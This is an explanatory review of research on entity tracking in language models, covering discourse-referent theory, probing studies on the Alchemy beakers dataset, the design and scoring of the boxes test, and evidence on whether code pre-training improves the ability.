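# Entity tracking in language models: whether it arises from next-token pre-training and how it is measured

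## Entities, their states and training by next-word prediction

Entity tracking is the ability to say, after reading a text, what state each thing it mentions is in. Suppose Nora puts a key in the drawer and a letter in the tin. Later she moves the key to the tin, takes the letter out and posts it. A reader who has tracked these changes knows that the tin now holds the key but not the letter.

Nora, the key, the letter, the drawer and the tin are *entities*, which are persons, objects or containers that a text introduces and can refer to again. An entity's *state* is what is true of it at a given point in the text, so the key's state changes from "in the drawer" to "in the tin". A sentence that changes a state is an *operation*. The question at the end is a *query*, which can also be an unfinished sentence such as "The key is in the". Entity tracking means giving the right state of an entity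 after the operations in the text.

One sentence of the story gives the answer about the key. To answer the question about the tin, the reader has to combine what went in with what came out. Some states never appear in the text. For example, the drawer is empty at the end, as far as the story goes. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) give nearly the same example, in which someone takes a key out of a box that held nothing else and readers infer at once that the box is empty.

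Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, mainly to predict the next word of a text, and don't build entity tracking into them. Large models can still track entities, at least in short stories. Drożdż and Heilbron gave stories with up to four objects to Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which each have around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both made almost no mistakes. Researchers disagree about where the ability comes from, how small a model can have it, and what happens inside the model when it answers.

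### Introducing, co-referring, binding and tracking

Following a story takes several skills, and a careless test can measure one instead of another. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, use a recipe to distinguish some of these skills. The cook puts eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder in a bowl, mixes them into "a light batter", and then makes sure that "the final batter" has no lumps. The phrase "a bowl" introduces a new entity, while "the final batter" refers to the same thing as "a light batter". Recognizing that the two phrases refer to the same thing is *coreference resolution*. Tracking means following the eggs as they change from separate ingredients into part of what is in the bowl.

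Recognising a new entity takes more than spotting the word "a", because "a" does not always introduce one. After "Arthur owns a dog", a writer can refer to the dog as "it", but after "Arthur doesn't own a dog" there is no dog to refer to. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, found that the early OpenAI models GPT-2 and GPT-3 were only partly sensitive to this difference.

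*Binding* means linking an entity to its attribute when nothing changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it a prerequisite of tracking. In the paper's example, a text places an apple in Box 1, moves on to other things, and stops at "Box 1 contains the". A model has to connect the apple with the right box, which takes some work when there are seven, but it can copy the answer from the text. Binding doesn't account for changes, so someone who could only bind would say that Nora's key is in the drawer.

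A model can score well through binding alone on a test where most things stay in place, even if it is called a tracking test. To avoid this, Kim and Schuster built the boxes test, in which a model completes "Box 2 contains" after a series of moves. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because tracking relies on the other abilities and any of them may have failed. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that models might differ on their test because some are better at composing the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

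### A file with a card for every entity

Long before language models existed, linguists had the idea that following a text requires keeping a record of its entities. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen imagined a device that reads a text, stores its content and answers questions about it. Karttunen wrote that, at the very least, the device would have to build a file with a record for every individual in the text, and add to each record the information the text gives about that individual. Karttunen did not think such a device was practical at the time, but wanted to work out in the abstract what it would have to be able to do.

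Irene Heim based a theory of meaning on the idea of a file in 1982. Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* compares the file to a historian's card index, with one card per topic and cross-references between cards. Fraurud's *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse* (1990) quotes Heim's rule that an indefinite phrase ("a key") starts a new card and a definite one ("the key") updates an old card. Fraurud thought this too simple. About 61% of the definite noun phrases in the study, which used eleven Swedish non-fiction texts, had no earlier mention to refer back to. Real prose therefore signals which card to update less clearly than textbook examples do.

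Hans Kamp had independently arrived at a very similar theory, discourse representation theory, in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory*, its basic idea is that a hearer builds up a mental representation as the discourse unfolds, and that every incoming sentence prompts additions to it. "A farmer chased a donkey" gives

[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

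where x and y are *discourse referents*, which stand for the things under discussion, and the rest is what the hearer has learned about them. If the next sentence is "He caught it", the hearer adds two more referents, v and w, with the condition caught(v, w). Both need an antecedent. The hearer most likely sets v = x and w = y, which leaves

[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y), caught(x, y)].

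Adding x introduces an entity, and setting v = x expresses coreference. The farmer example has no operation that makes an earlier condition false. If a reader of Nora's story only added conditions, the record would end with both in(key, drawer) and in(key, tin). The reader has to delete the older condition, or at least know which came last.

These theories are about human hearers and leave open how a machine would have to track entities. In particular, Karttunen's requirement can be met without writing each record while reading. A reader who still has the text can wait for the question and then look back. Kim and Schuster think such a reader is the fair comparison for the models they test, which can access any earlier word in their input.

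### Training on the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the training procedure takes a large body of text and, at each position, has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. It then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really does come next would have had a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity to bring down is

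L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the sum, over all positions, of how surprising each token was given the ones before it.

This formula has no term for entities, so tracking them lowers the loss only where it helps the model predict a token. Suppose Nora's story continues "Nora opened the tin and took out the". A model that puts most of its probability on "key" has a lower loss here than one that favours "letter". It is an empirical question how often ordinary prose has places like this, and whether a simpler guess would work almost as well. Kim and Schuster point out that eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model may learn where eggs usually go instead of tracking each move.

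The same formula applies to code, since a program is also a sequence of tokens. If one line of a program records what a list holds after an addition and a deletion, predicting that line takes much the same bookkeeping as predicting what is in the tin. Adding code to the training data does not change the objective. Kim and Schuster, for example, describe a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series as trained with the usual language-modelling objective on a mixture of text and code, then tuned with human feedback. Evidence that code helps entity tracking is therefore not evidence against the view that entity tracking arises from next-token prediction.

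This long first stage is *pre-training*, and the model it produces is a *base model*. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as on an exam paper. *Instruction tuning* is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and developers often add a stage that uses people's ratings of the model's output. Both are forms of *fine-tuning*, which is any further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

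Almost all the models in this field are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others, and a further step transforms the result. The lists of numbers at the various layers are the model's *activations*, and those at the last token of the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token. Because attention in a next-token model cannot use later tokens, the activations at "moves the key" cannot depend on a question that comes three sentences later, though the activations at the question can depend on the whole story. A model could therefore answer by keeping a *running state*, an internal record of all the entities that it updates with each operation, or by doing a *look-up at the query*, gathering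 the relevant mentions once the query identifies them. The number of layers is also fixed, which limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out before it produces a token, however long the story is.

### Three claims about what is missing

Bender and Koller (2020) raise the best-known general doubt about such training in *Climbing towards NLU*, where they argue that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Form means the words themselves, which are all a language model gets in pre-training. Entity tracking lets researchers examine this doubt in a specific case. The state of the tin depends on what the sentences mean, and Kim and Schuster reason that a model with the ability to track it should do equally well whether the text is about beakers or recipes and however it is phrased. A good score would show that training on form can yield at least one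 thing that people normally achieve by understanding, but it would not refute Bender and Koller, since the model's answer is also just words.

When a model fails, it is tempting to say that next-word prediction "isn't enough". That phrase runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

The most sweeping claim is that the *objective* is insufficient, so that no amount of next-token prediction on any text will produce entity tracking. Bender and Koller's argument points in this direction, and if it applied here, training on code should not help, because code is also form. A single base model that tracks entities after training only on next-token prediction would refute this claim.

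A narrower claim is that next-word prediction can teach entity tracking, but ordinary prose gives models too few opportunities to learn it, so they need some other kind of text, such as code. Testing this properly requires pairs of models that differ in the share of code in their training data and in as little else as possible.

Another possibility is that pre-training on prose does produce the ability, but the base model does not show it until someone trains it further or prompts it differently.

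Under all three explanations, we would expect a base model trained on prose to answer wrongly in the simplest experiment, where it is just asked a question. Kim and Schuster's conclusion that "pretraining on text corpora alone does not make this capacity surface" fits a shortage in the data and a hidden ability about equally well. They also fine-tuned T5, a smaller model pre-trained mainly to fill gaps in prose, and it became almost perfect on new items in the same format. A copy that started from random parameters and received the same fine-tuning mostly answered that the box was empty. Pre-training had therefore clearly contributed something. This may have been tracking itself or enough English to learn tracking quickly, because fine-tuning on box puzzles can teach a skill as well as uncover one.

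Drożdż and Heilbron have better evidence for a hidden ability. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open family of models, in two ways on the same stories. First, they asked the model to name an object's location in a single word. Second, they checked, without asking a question, whether the model gave a higher probability to a continuation that fits the story than to one that doesn't. Instruction tuning raised the one-word scores by as much as 52.4 percentage points. It didn't improve scores on the continuation test, where guessing gives 50%, and the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the base models could already track objects and mainly lacked practice in answering questions. But it doesn't show whether training on prose alone is sufficient, because OLMo 2's pre-training data includes code, as Drożdż and Heilbron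 acknowledge.

Researchers have proposed four views on whether and how language models track entities. Kim and Schuster hold that training on code brings out entity tracking and that training on prose alone does not. Drożdż and Heilbron reply that ordinary pre-training, with whatever code it includes, is enough even at 410 million parameters, provided that the test is a readable story and not a puzzle about numbered boxes. Tang and colleagues, who examined activations as well as answers, conclude that models do not keep a running record of states but gather the information they need when the query arrives. A more theoretical line of work, which Tang and colleagues review, argues that the transformer architecture itself limits tracking, because a model with a fixed number of layers can follow only so many changes unless it writes out intermediate steps before answering.

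## How entity tracking is tested

To test whether a language model tracks entities, researchers mainly either look for the entities' states in its activations or ask it for a state and check the answer. With either method, a model can score well without tracking any changes in state if the texts are badly chosen. The boxes test, which Drożdż and Heilbron call the most influential earlier evaluation of entity tracking, grew out of a dispute over one such score.

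### Reading the contents of beakers from activations

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, examined the activations of T5 (220 million parameters) and BART (139 million), two models pre-trained mainly on prose such as web pages, books and news. Both models have an *encoder*, which processes the whole input before the model generates any output. Attention in an encoder works in both directions, unlike in a next-token model, so the activations at an early word can depend on later sentences.

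Most of the dispute concerns Alchemy, a dataset about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists the beakers' contents in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, without showing them what the beakers contained afterwards. They then froze the models and trained a *probing classifier*, or probe, a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information from a model's activations.

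For each beaker, the probe takes the activations at the words that give the initial contents and averages them into one list of numbers, h. It multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a list of numbers b. Li and colleagues also turned every possible final state into a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 3 red", and ran it through the same encoder. This gave them a list e(v, c) for each amount v and colour c. The probe's answer is the amount and colour that maximise the dot product

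e(v, c) · (W h + b),

which is largest when the two lists match best. The probe learns only W and b, which makes it a *linear* probe. Li and colleagues kept it this simple on purpose. They wanted a probe too weak to work out the states from the text, so that it would have to rely on what the model had already computed.

The probe predicts a beaker's final contents from the encoder's representations of the words that describe its initial contents. If the contents have changed, the probe should succeed only if those representations also include the effect of later instructions.

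The probe named the right contents for about three quarters of the beakers, which was more than any of the baselines managed:

| Source of the prediction | Beakers right |
|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% |
| Probe on a transformer with random parameters | 64.9% |
| Always the beaker's initial contents | 62.7% |
| Always the most common final contents | 32.4% |

Fine-tuning on Alchemy mattered little for T5, where the probe still reached 74.1% without it. On a model that was fine-tuned but not pre-trained, the probe reached only 62.8%. Li and colleagues concluded that both models represent the states of entities and that pre-training is mainly responsible. They acknowledged that the representations were far from perfect. The probe got all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of cases with T5 and 7.6% with BART.

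### Most of the score came from easy beakers

Kim and Schuster re-examined the Alchemy results to see which beakers the probe had got right. One of their examples has three beakers, holding 1 unit of green liquid, 2 of red and 3 of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first and then mix. Afterward, the first beaker holds 4 units of brown, the second still holds 2 of red, and the third is empty.

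Only the first of these beakers requires much tracking. The correct answer for the second repeats the opening description. The third is empty because someone poured it out, so its earlier contents don't affect the answer.

Each instruction changes at most two of the seven beakers, so easy cases like these dominate the dataset. The contents were the same as at the start for 62.7% of the beaker states that the probe had to name. Another 24.9% had held some liquid at the start and were now empty. That makes 87.6% trivial cases and leaves 12.4% that require combining the description with the instructions. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and on 3.1% of the rest. Weighting the two accuracies by their shares gives

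0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% = 76.0% + 0.4% = 76.4%,

which is about the accuracy that Li and colleagues reported. The non-trivial cases contributed less than half a percentage point of it. A probe that failed on every one of them could still have scored 87.6%, well above what this one achieved.

Li and colleagues' own error analysis for BART is consistent with this. The probe's error rate was 13.3% for beakers whose contents had stayed the same and 44.6% for those whose contents had changed. In every error, the probe predicted either the beaker's initial contents (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%). It seems to have mostly chosen between these two answers, which is enough for the trivial cases but almost useless for the others.

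Kim and Schuster's division is slightly rough, because some of the cases they count as trivial do require tracking. A beaker that loses one unit at a time ends up empty only if it started with the right amount. I doubt this changes much, given how rarely the probe succeeded elsewhere.

The 3.1% also comes from one linear probe applied to one set of words, and Kim and Schuster leave open whether the result reflects a problem with the setup or with the models.

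They found a similar problem in Li and colleagues' other dataset, TextWorld, which consists of transcripts of simple text-based games. There the probe classified statements such as "the wooden door is closed" as true, false or unknown, and with T5 it was correct for 96.9% of the entities. But some statements were true in every game, such as the one placing the chest of drawers in the bedroom. Giving the most common answer from the training data, without looking at the transcript, scored 88.5%.

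### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what. On Alchemy, a probe's accuracy of 75.5% is far above 32.4% but only 10.6 points above the 64.9% that a probe got from a transformer with random parameters. Even an untrained network passes on much of the information in its input, and a probe can learn to read it.

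A probe can also do some of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To separate the two, they give the probe a *control task*, in which the labels are random, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

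A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. *Probing Classifiers* reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, still describes control tasks as the way to check whether high accuracy reflects the activations or the probe.

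Li and colleagues ran a related check in which the probe read a beaker's contents from the words describing a different beaker. It barely beat the 32.4% baseline, so the probe depends on information stored at the words describing the correct beaker. That information could be the beaker's updated state, but the check can't rule out that it is the initial contents plus some trace of the word "drain".

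Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the model may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read. Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder, the part of the model that writes text, to write out the beakers' final contents from the same encoder's output. It got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. They suggest that the encoder stores some of the state in a non-linear form. But the decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe, so it may have learned to carry out some of the instructions itself.

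Even an accurate and selective probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Tang and colleagues did this with the boxes test. When a sentence removed a jar from Box 2, their probes detected the removal from the activations at the word "jar" and, more accurately, from those at the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number did not affect whether the model named the jar, so the model was not using the signal that was easier to read. Erasing the signal at "jar" in the early layers made the model include the jar in its answers again.

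Li and colleagues had run their own intervention on Alchemy. They took two texts with the same opening description. The first then emptied beaker A, and the second emptied beaker B. They ran both texts through the encoder and, in the activations for the first text, replaced those at the description of beaker B with the ones from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the activations contain current states, the model should now behave as if both beakers were empty and avoid instructions that use either.

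With the mixed activations, 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts. BART reached 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. Unlike the probe, this result provides evidence that the activations at a beaker's description affect what the model writes next.

Kim and Schuster object that the replaced activations always came from a text in which someone had drained the beaker completely. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the word "drain" changes the activations for the description, and that the model responds to this change. To show that the activations contain a full state, such as 4 units of brown, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with instructions that don't reveal the result.

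Some behavioural evidence also suggests that these models do not make good use of states. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BART in the same way and checked, for 100 Alchemy items, whether the next instruction it rated most probable could be carried out. It could in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for instructions picked at random. When they also trained BART to write out the contents of the beakers, the figure rose to between 70% and 74%, so a model of this size can do much better than chance. Li and colleagues' intervention used models fine-tuned on computer-generated instructions and concerned only empty beakers, so both findings may be correct.

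### The boxes test

Kim and Schuster decided to test answers instead of activations, and to generate the texts by program so that they could control what gives an answer away. They set four requirements:

- Correct answers should not follow patterns that are common in pre-training data. The test therefore uses numbered boxes and ordinary nouns for things that could fit in one, since a model is unlikely to have learned that brains end up in Box 4.
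- No single word or phrase should reveal a state without the earlier text. For this reason there is no operation that simply empties a box, as "drain" does for a beaker.
- If the model sees examples or receives fine-tuning, that material should share few words with the test items. The basic version doesn't meet this requirement, but a variant with different wording does.
- A model should not be able to answer by filling new names into an example it has seen. Kim and Schuster give every opening description a signature, such as 2111111 when the first box holds two objects and the others one each. They made sure that no signature occurs in both the training and the test data.

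The test also avoids some of Alchemy's demands beyond tracking, such as adding up units of liquid or knowing that red and green make brown.

Each scenario has 7 boxes, with objects drawn from a list of 100 nouns. A box can hold at most 3 objects, and the expected number at the start is 2. A program then picks 12 random operations, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. It picks only operations that are possible at that point, so it never removes a book from a box that doesn't contain it. Fixed templates turn the scenario into English.

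The model has to complete "Box N contains" for every box, before the first operation and after each of the 12. That makes 7 × 13 = 91 items per scenario and 200,200 items for all 2,200 scenarios. Kim and Schuster set aside 990 scenarios, or 90,090 items, for testing. To save money, they used a sample of about 5,000 items for some of their experiments with OpenAI's models.

### One item by hand

One of Kim and Schuster's examples has five operations. The glass goes from Box 6 to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, the guitar goes from Box 2 to Box 6, milk goes into Box 4, and the mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3. The query is about Box 6.

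| Box | At the start | What happens to it | Operations | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | nothing | 0 | painting |
| 1 | bell | nothing | 0 | bell |
| 2 | guitar | guitar out | 1 | empty |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | mirror and sheet out | 1 | egg |
| 4 | chemical | glass in, milk in | 2 | chemical, glass, milk |
| 5 | disk, wire | gift in | 1 | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | glass, knife | glass out, guitar in | 2 | knife, guitar |

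The answer is the guitar and the knife. The counts add up to 7 because each of the two moves affects two boxes. A query about Box 0 or Box 1 would be trivial despite the five operations in the text, because the model could copy the answer from the opening description. Text length is therefore a poor measure of how much tracking a query needs.

A box can also end up with its original contents after several operations, for instance if the knife is taken out of Box 6 and later put back. Kim and Schuster plot these cases separately because a model that only repeats the opening description would get them right.

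### Scoring and the random baseline

An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. "The guitar" alone would get no credit for Box 6. Kim and Schuster accept the objects in any order, with or without "the", and with commas or "and" between them.

Accuracy is reported separately for each number of operations that affected the queried box, from 0 to 7. Items with more operations are harder and much rarer, so a single average would mostly reflect the easy items.

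The baseline for comparison picks between 0 and 3 objects at random from those that share a clause with the queried box. In the example, the glass, the knife and the guitar share a clause with Box 6. If each number of objects is equally likely, the baseline picks two a quarter of the time, and one of the three possible pairs is correct, so its chance of success is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or about 8%. Drawing from all 13 objects in the text would succeed about once in 312 attempts.

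This is a demanding baseline because it already uses information about which objects have been involved with the box, but not whether they went in or came out. A model that clearly beats it must be using some of that missing information, though a fixed rule that falls short of tracking might also beat it.

### Variants of the test

Kim and Schuster made three variants to rule out particular shortcuts. In *AltForms*, the examples that the model sees before the test item use different words from it. The examples might involve taking a furby out of "Container A", while the test item is about removing a car from Box 1. The two sets of phrases share only the words "the" and "into", so a model that only imitates the wording of the examples should fail.

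*MoveContents* adds an operation that moves everything from one box to another without naming the objects. In one item, Box 2 contains the tea and Box 6 is empty. The contents of Box 2 are moved into Box 6, followed by a letter from Box 0. Box 6 now contains the letter and the tea, but no clause mentions both the tea and Box 6. Collecting the objects mentioned alongside Box 6 would give only the letter, and the random baseline can't get this item right either.

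In *AmbiRef*, object names include adjectives, and a text can contain both a red guitar and a blue one. An operation leaves out the adjective when the box contains only one object of that kind. A reader can understand "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6" only by knowing that the guitar in Box 2 is the blue one, and the answer has to include the colour.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Kim and Schuster also varied how the training data differed from the test data. In one version, the training texts have at most two operations and the test texts have up to twelve. In another, the training texts use rare names such as "pomelo" and the test texts use ordinary ones.

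Other researchers have changed the test. In the original, an opening such as "Box 1 contains the apple" matches the query "Box 1 contains" word for word, so a model can find the earlier match and copy what follows. Tang and colleagues write "The apple is in Box 1" to prevent this. For most of their analyses they also end the query with "the", so they have to leave out empty boxes, since "Box 1 contains the nothing" is ungrammatical. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

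### Reading a reported score

An overall accuracy on the boxes test can be almost meaningless without the split by number of operations. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, report that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama got 28.67% of items right overall. It was right on 97.93% of the items where no operation had affected the box and on 4.34% of the others. If x is the share of items with no such operation, then

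97.93x + 4.34(1 − x) = 28.67,

which gives x ≈ 0.26. About a quarter of the items were trivial, and they account for nearly all of the score.

The overall figure can even rank two models in the wrong order. FLoat, a version of the same model with extra arithmetic training, scored slightly lower overall (27.55%) but slightly higher on the non-trivial items (5.85%). It is also important to check that the split counts only operations on the queried box, not all operations in the text.

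Scores should also be compared with a random baseline. Neither model beat it on non-trivial items, so despite the rise from 4.34% to 5.85%, there is no good evidence that either was tracking anything. The comparison should be made at each number of operations, because a model can be well above the baseline after one operation and no better than it after five.

Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. Tang and colleagues gave the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the same items with four different prompts, and got these accuracies:

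| Prompt | 1 operation | 2 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to complete, nothing else | 28.8% | 56.3% | 26.4% |
| Instructions, no examples | 75.2% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| Two examples | 91.3% | 73.7% | 57.3% |
| Two examples, answering for all boxes | 91.5% | 78.6% | 55.3% |

With one operation, the score ranges from 28.8% to 91.5%. With the most minimal prompt, the model did much better after two operations than after one, which is hard to explain if the score measures only tracking. Empty boxes may be part of the reason. Tang and colleagues found that another model, CodeLlama-13B, made many of its errors by failing to answer "nothing" when a box was empty. Leaving out empty boxes raised its accuracy after one operation from 5.1% to 12.6%.

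The best prompt also differs between models. Kim and Schuster wanted each model to list the contents of all seven boxes, but Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, often stopped after the first, so they asked it about one box at a time. OpenAI's models did worse when asked that way, so Kim and Schuster still had them list all seven. Using the same prompt for every model would have put either Flan-T5 or OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

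Finally, a score depends on *decoding*, the method used to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. Small models often break the required format or skip a box, and under exact scoring this counts as a failure to track. Kim and colleagues therefore allowed only tokens that fit the format. This can raise a small model's score without improving its tracking.

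The rule for where an answer ends also matters. Tang and colleagues stop at the first punctuation mark, which would cut off a list with commas that Kim and Schuster would accept. When choosing items for their analysis of activations, they require only the first token of the answer to be right, so a model succeeds on a box with three objects as soon as it begins to name one of them. Drożdż and Heilbron consider their continuation test more sensitive for small models than any test based on written answers.

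## The view that text alone is not enough and code brings the ability out

The view that prose is not enough comes from the first results on the boxes test. In January 2023, Kim and Schuster gave the test to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained mainly on prose, and to GPT-3.5, which was trained on both prose and code. GPT-3 failed and GPT-3.5 did much better. Kim and Schuster concluded that models trained mainly on prose do not track entities "out of the box", and that adding code to the pre-training data considerably improves the ability. A year later, Kim and colleagues tested the claim about code on open models with better-documented training.

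All these models are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate what current systems can do. They are still useful for studying the effect of code, because some come in pairs that differ mainly in how much code they were trained on.

### GPT-3 repeated the opening description

Kim and Schuster first tested four models: GPT-3 (davinci), GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), and Flan-T5 with 250 million and 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, two worked examples and the test item. They plotted the results separately for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents were the same as at the start.

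Flan-T5 was nearly always right when a box's final contents matched the opening description and nearly always wrong when they had changed. A model that repeats the opening description regardless of the operations would produce this pattern. GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description too, but less reliably. Its accuracy was much lower when several operations had returned a box to its original contents than when nothing had happened to the box. The operations seem to have disrupted GPT-3's answers without correctly updating them.

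Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, but after seven operations it still gave the exact contents in more than 25% of cases. In the sample Kim and colleagues later used, the random baseline was right on 8% to 13% of boxes with five to seven operations.

The two examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 a little, but they were not the source of its ability to track entities. When Kim and Schuster used the AltForms variant, in which the examples share almost no words with the test item, accuracy dropped slightly, and only for boxes with more than two operations. It also dropped only slightly when they removed the examples.

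MoveContents and AmbiRef, the variants in which operations leave out object names or adjectives, were harder. GPT-3.5 beat the random baseline on both after a few operations, but its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. Collecting the names that appear alongside a box helps a model least in these variants, so they test tracking most clearly. GPT-3.5's results are therefore good evidence of some tracking, but its tracking was weakest on these two variants.

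### Six models to separate code from human feedback

GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in at least two ways. OpenAI had trained it on code, and had also tuned it using people's judgements of its answers. Kim and Schuster therefore compared six OpenAI models that combine these factors differently:

| Model | Pre-training data | Tuning after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | mainly prose | none |
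| davinci-instruct-beta (GPT-3) | mainly prose | human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | mainly prose | human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
| code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | prose and code | none |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | prose and code | human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | prose and code | reinforcement learning from human feedback |

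The results fitted the view that training on code was responsible, which predicted that all three GPT-3.5 models would outperform all three GPT-3 models, whatever their tuning. If human feedback were responsible, the four tuned models should have tracked entities and the two untuned ones should not have.

The base model code-davinci-002 did better than every version of GPT-3, even though it had no tuning on human feedback. Text-davinci-001 had the same kind of tuning as text-davinci-002 but did much worse. This counts against the idea that GPT-3 could already track entities and only needed training to follow instructions, since two kinds of such training did not bring the ability out.

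The evidence that code was responsible is weaker than the evidence that human feedback was not. OpenAI described text-davinci-002 as based on code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, so the three GPT-3.5 models are related. If the three GPT-3 models are too, the comparison is between only two pre-training runs. Code is one difference between those runs, but OpenAI published little about the others. It did not disclose GPT-3.5's size, which Kim and Schuster guessed was similar to GPT-3's. With only two runs to compare, any other improvement OpenAI made at the same time could have produced the same pattern.

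### What fine-tuning brought out of T5

Kim and Schuster's second experiment bears on whether pre-training gives models a hidden ability to track entities, although they designed it mainly to test whether a much smaller model could learn the task. They fine-tuned T5 on box items with one pass through the training data. The model became nearly perfect on new items in the same format, while a copy that started from random parameters failed.

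The more interesting results come from tests that differed from the training data:

- **New objects.** After training on rare names such as "pomelo", T5 did only slightly worse on ordinary ones.
- **More operations.** After training on texts with at most two operations, it was still right in more than 45% of cases on longer texts.
- **Different wording.** Its accuracy fell substantially when the training items were about containers instead of boxes and used other phrases, as in AltForms. It still beat the random baseline.
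- **Different wording and more operations.** It no longer beat the baseline.

T5 also made some mistakes on MoveContents and AmbiRef, even after training on similar items. Almost all of these mistakes were on items with an operation that the model could interpret only by knowing what was in the box.

The results with new objects and longer texts show that T5 had learned more than memorized answers. But if fine-tuning had only uncovered a general ability to track entities, the wording of the training items should have mattered much less. A person who can already follow such a text has no trouble when the word "box" is replaced with "container". GPT-3.5 performed well after a similar change, given only two examples.

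Flan-T5's failure supports the same conclusion. Its developers had tuned it on about 1,600 tasks with instructions, yet it had near-zero accuracy on non-trivial items. Training on box items therefore taught a model of this kind something that general practice in answering questions did not. The simplest explanation is that pre-training gave T5 a good command of English and perhaps some of the components of tracking, and that it learned the rest from the box items.

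This conclusion may not extend to larger models. T5 has a few hundred million parameters and learned mainly by filling gaps in text, so its need for fine-tuning is weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger that learned to predict the next token. The randomly initialised copy is also a very weak baseline, since it had to learn English from texts about boxes. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the skill T5 gained from fine-tuning would transfer to more natural texts.

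### Open models with and without extra code

Because OpenAI kept its training data secret, Kim and colleagues studied pairs of open models instead. In each pair, the developers made the second model by training the first further on additional code. The pairs were Llama 2 and Code Llama (at three sizes), DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma and CodeGemma. According to their developers, the models in each pair differ only in their training data.

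Kim and colleagues used the basic boxes test with two examples in the prompt. Of their 5,012 items, 3,709 were non-trivial, meaning at least one operation had affected the queried box. The table shows the percentage of non-trivial items each model got right, averaged from the paper's results for each number of operations. *Alignment tuning* is the paper's term for instruction tuning and training on human preferences.

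| Model | Base | Extra code | Alignment tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 5.8 | 11.2 | 24.9 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 17.9 | 40.4 | 24.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 49.2 | 59.4 | 53.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 6.5 | 38.4 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| Gemma, 8B | 24.0 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 39.4 |

The random baseline scores 14.1% on the same items.

Extra training on code improved the score in all five pairs, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek gained 32 percentage points. The smallest Llama 2 gained about 5 but remained below the baseline, so there is no good evidence that it could track anything with or without the extra code. Gemma gained about 6, mainly on boxes with one or two operations. Kim and colleagues found that neither Gemma nor CodeGemma beat the baseline on boxes with more than two operations.

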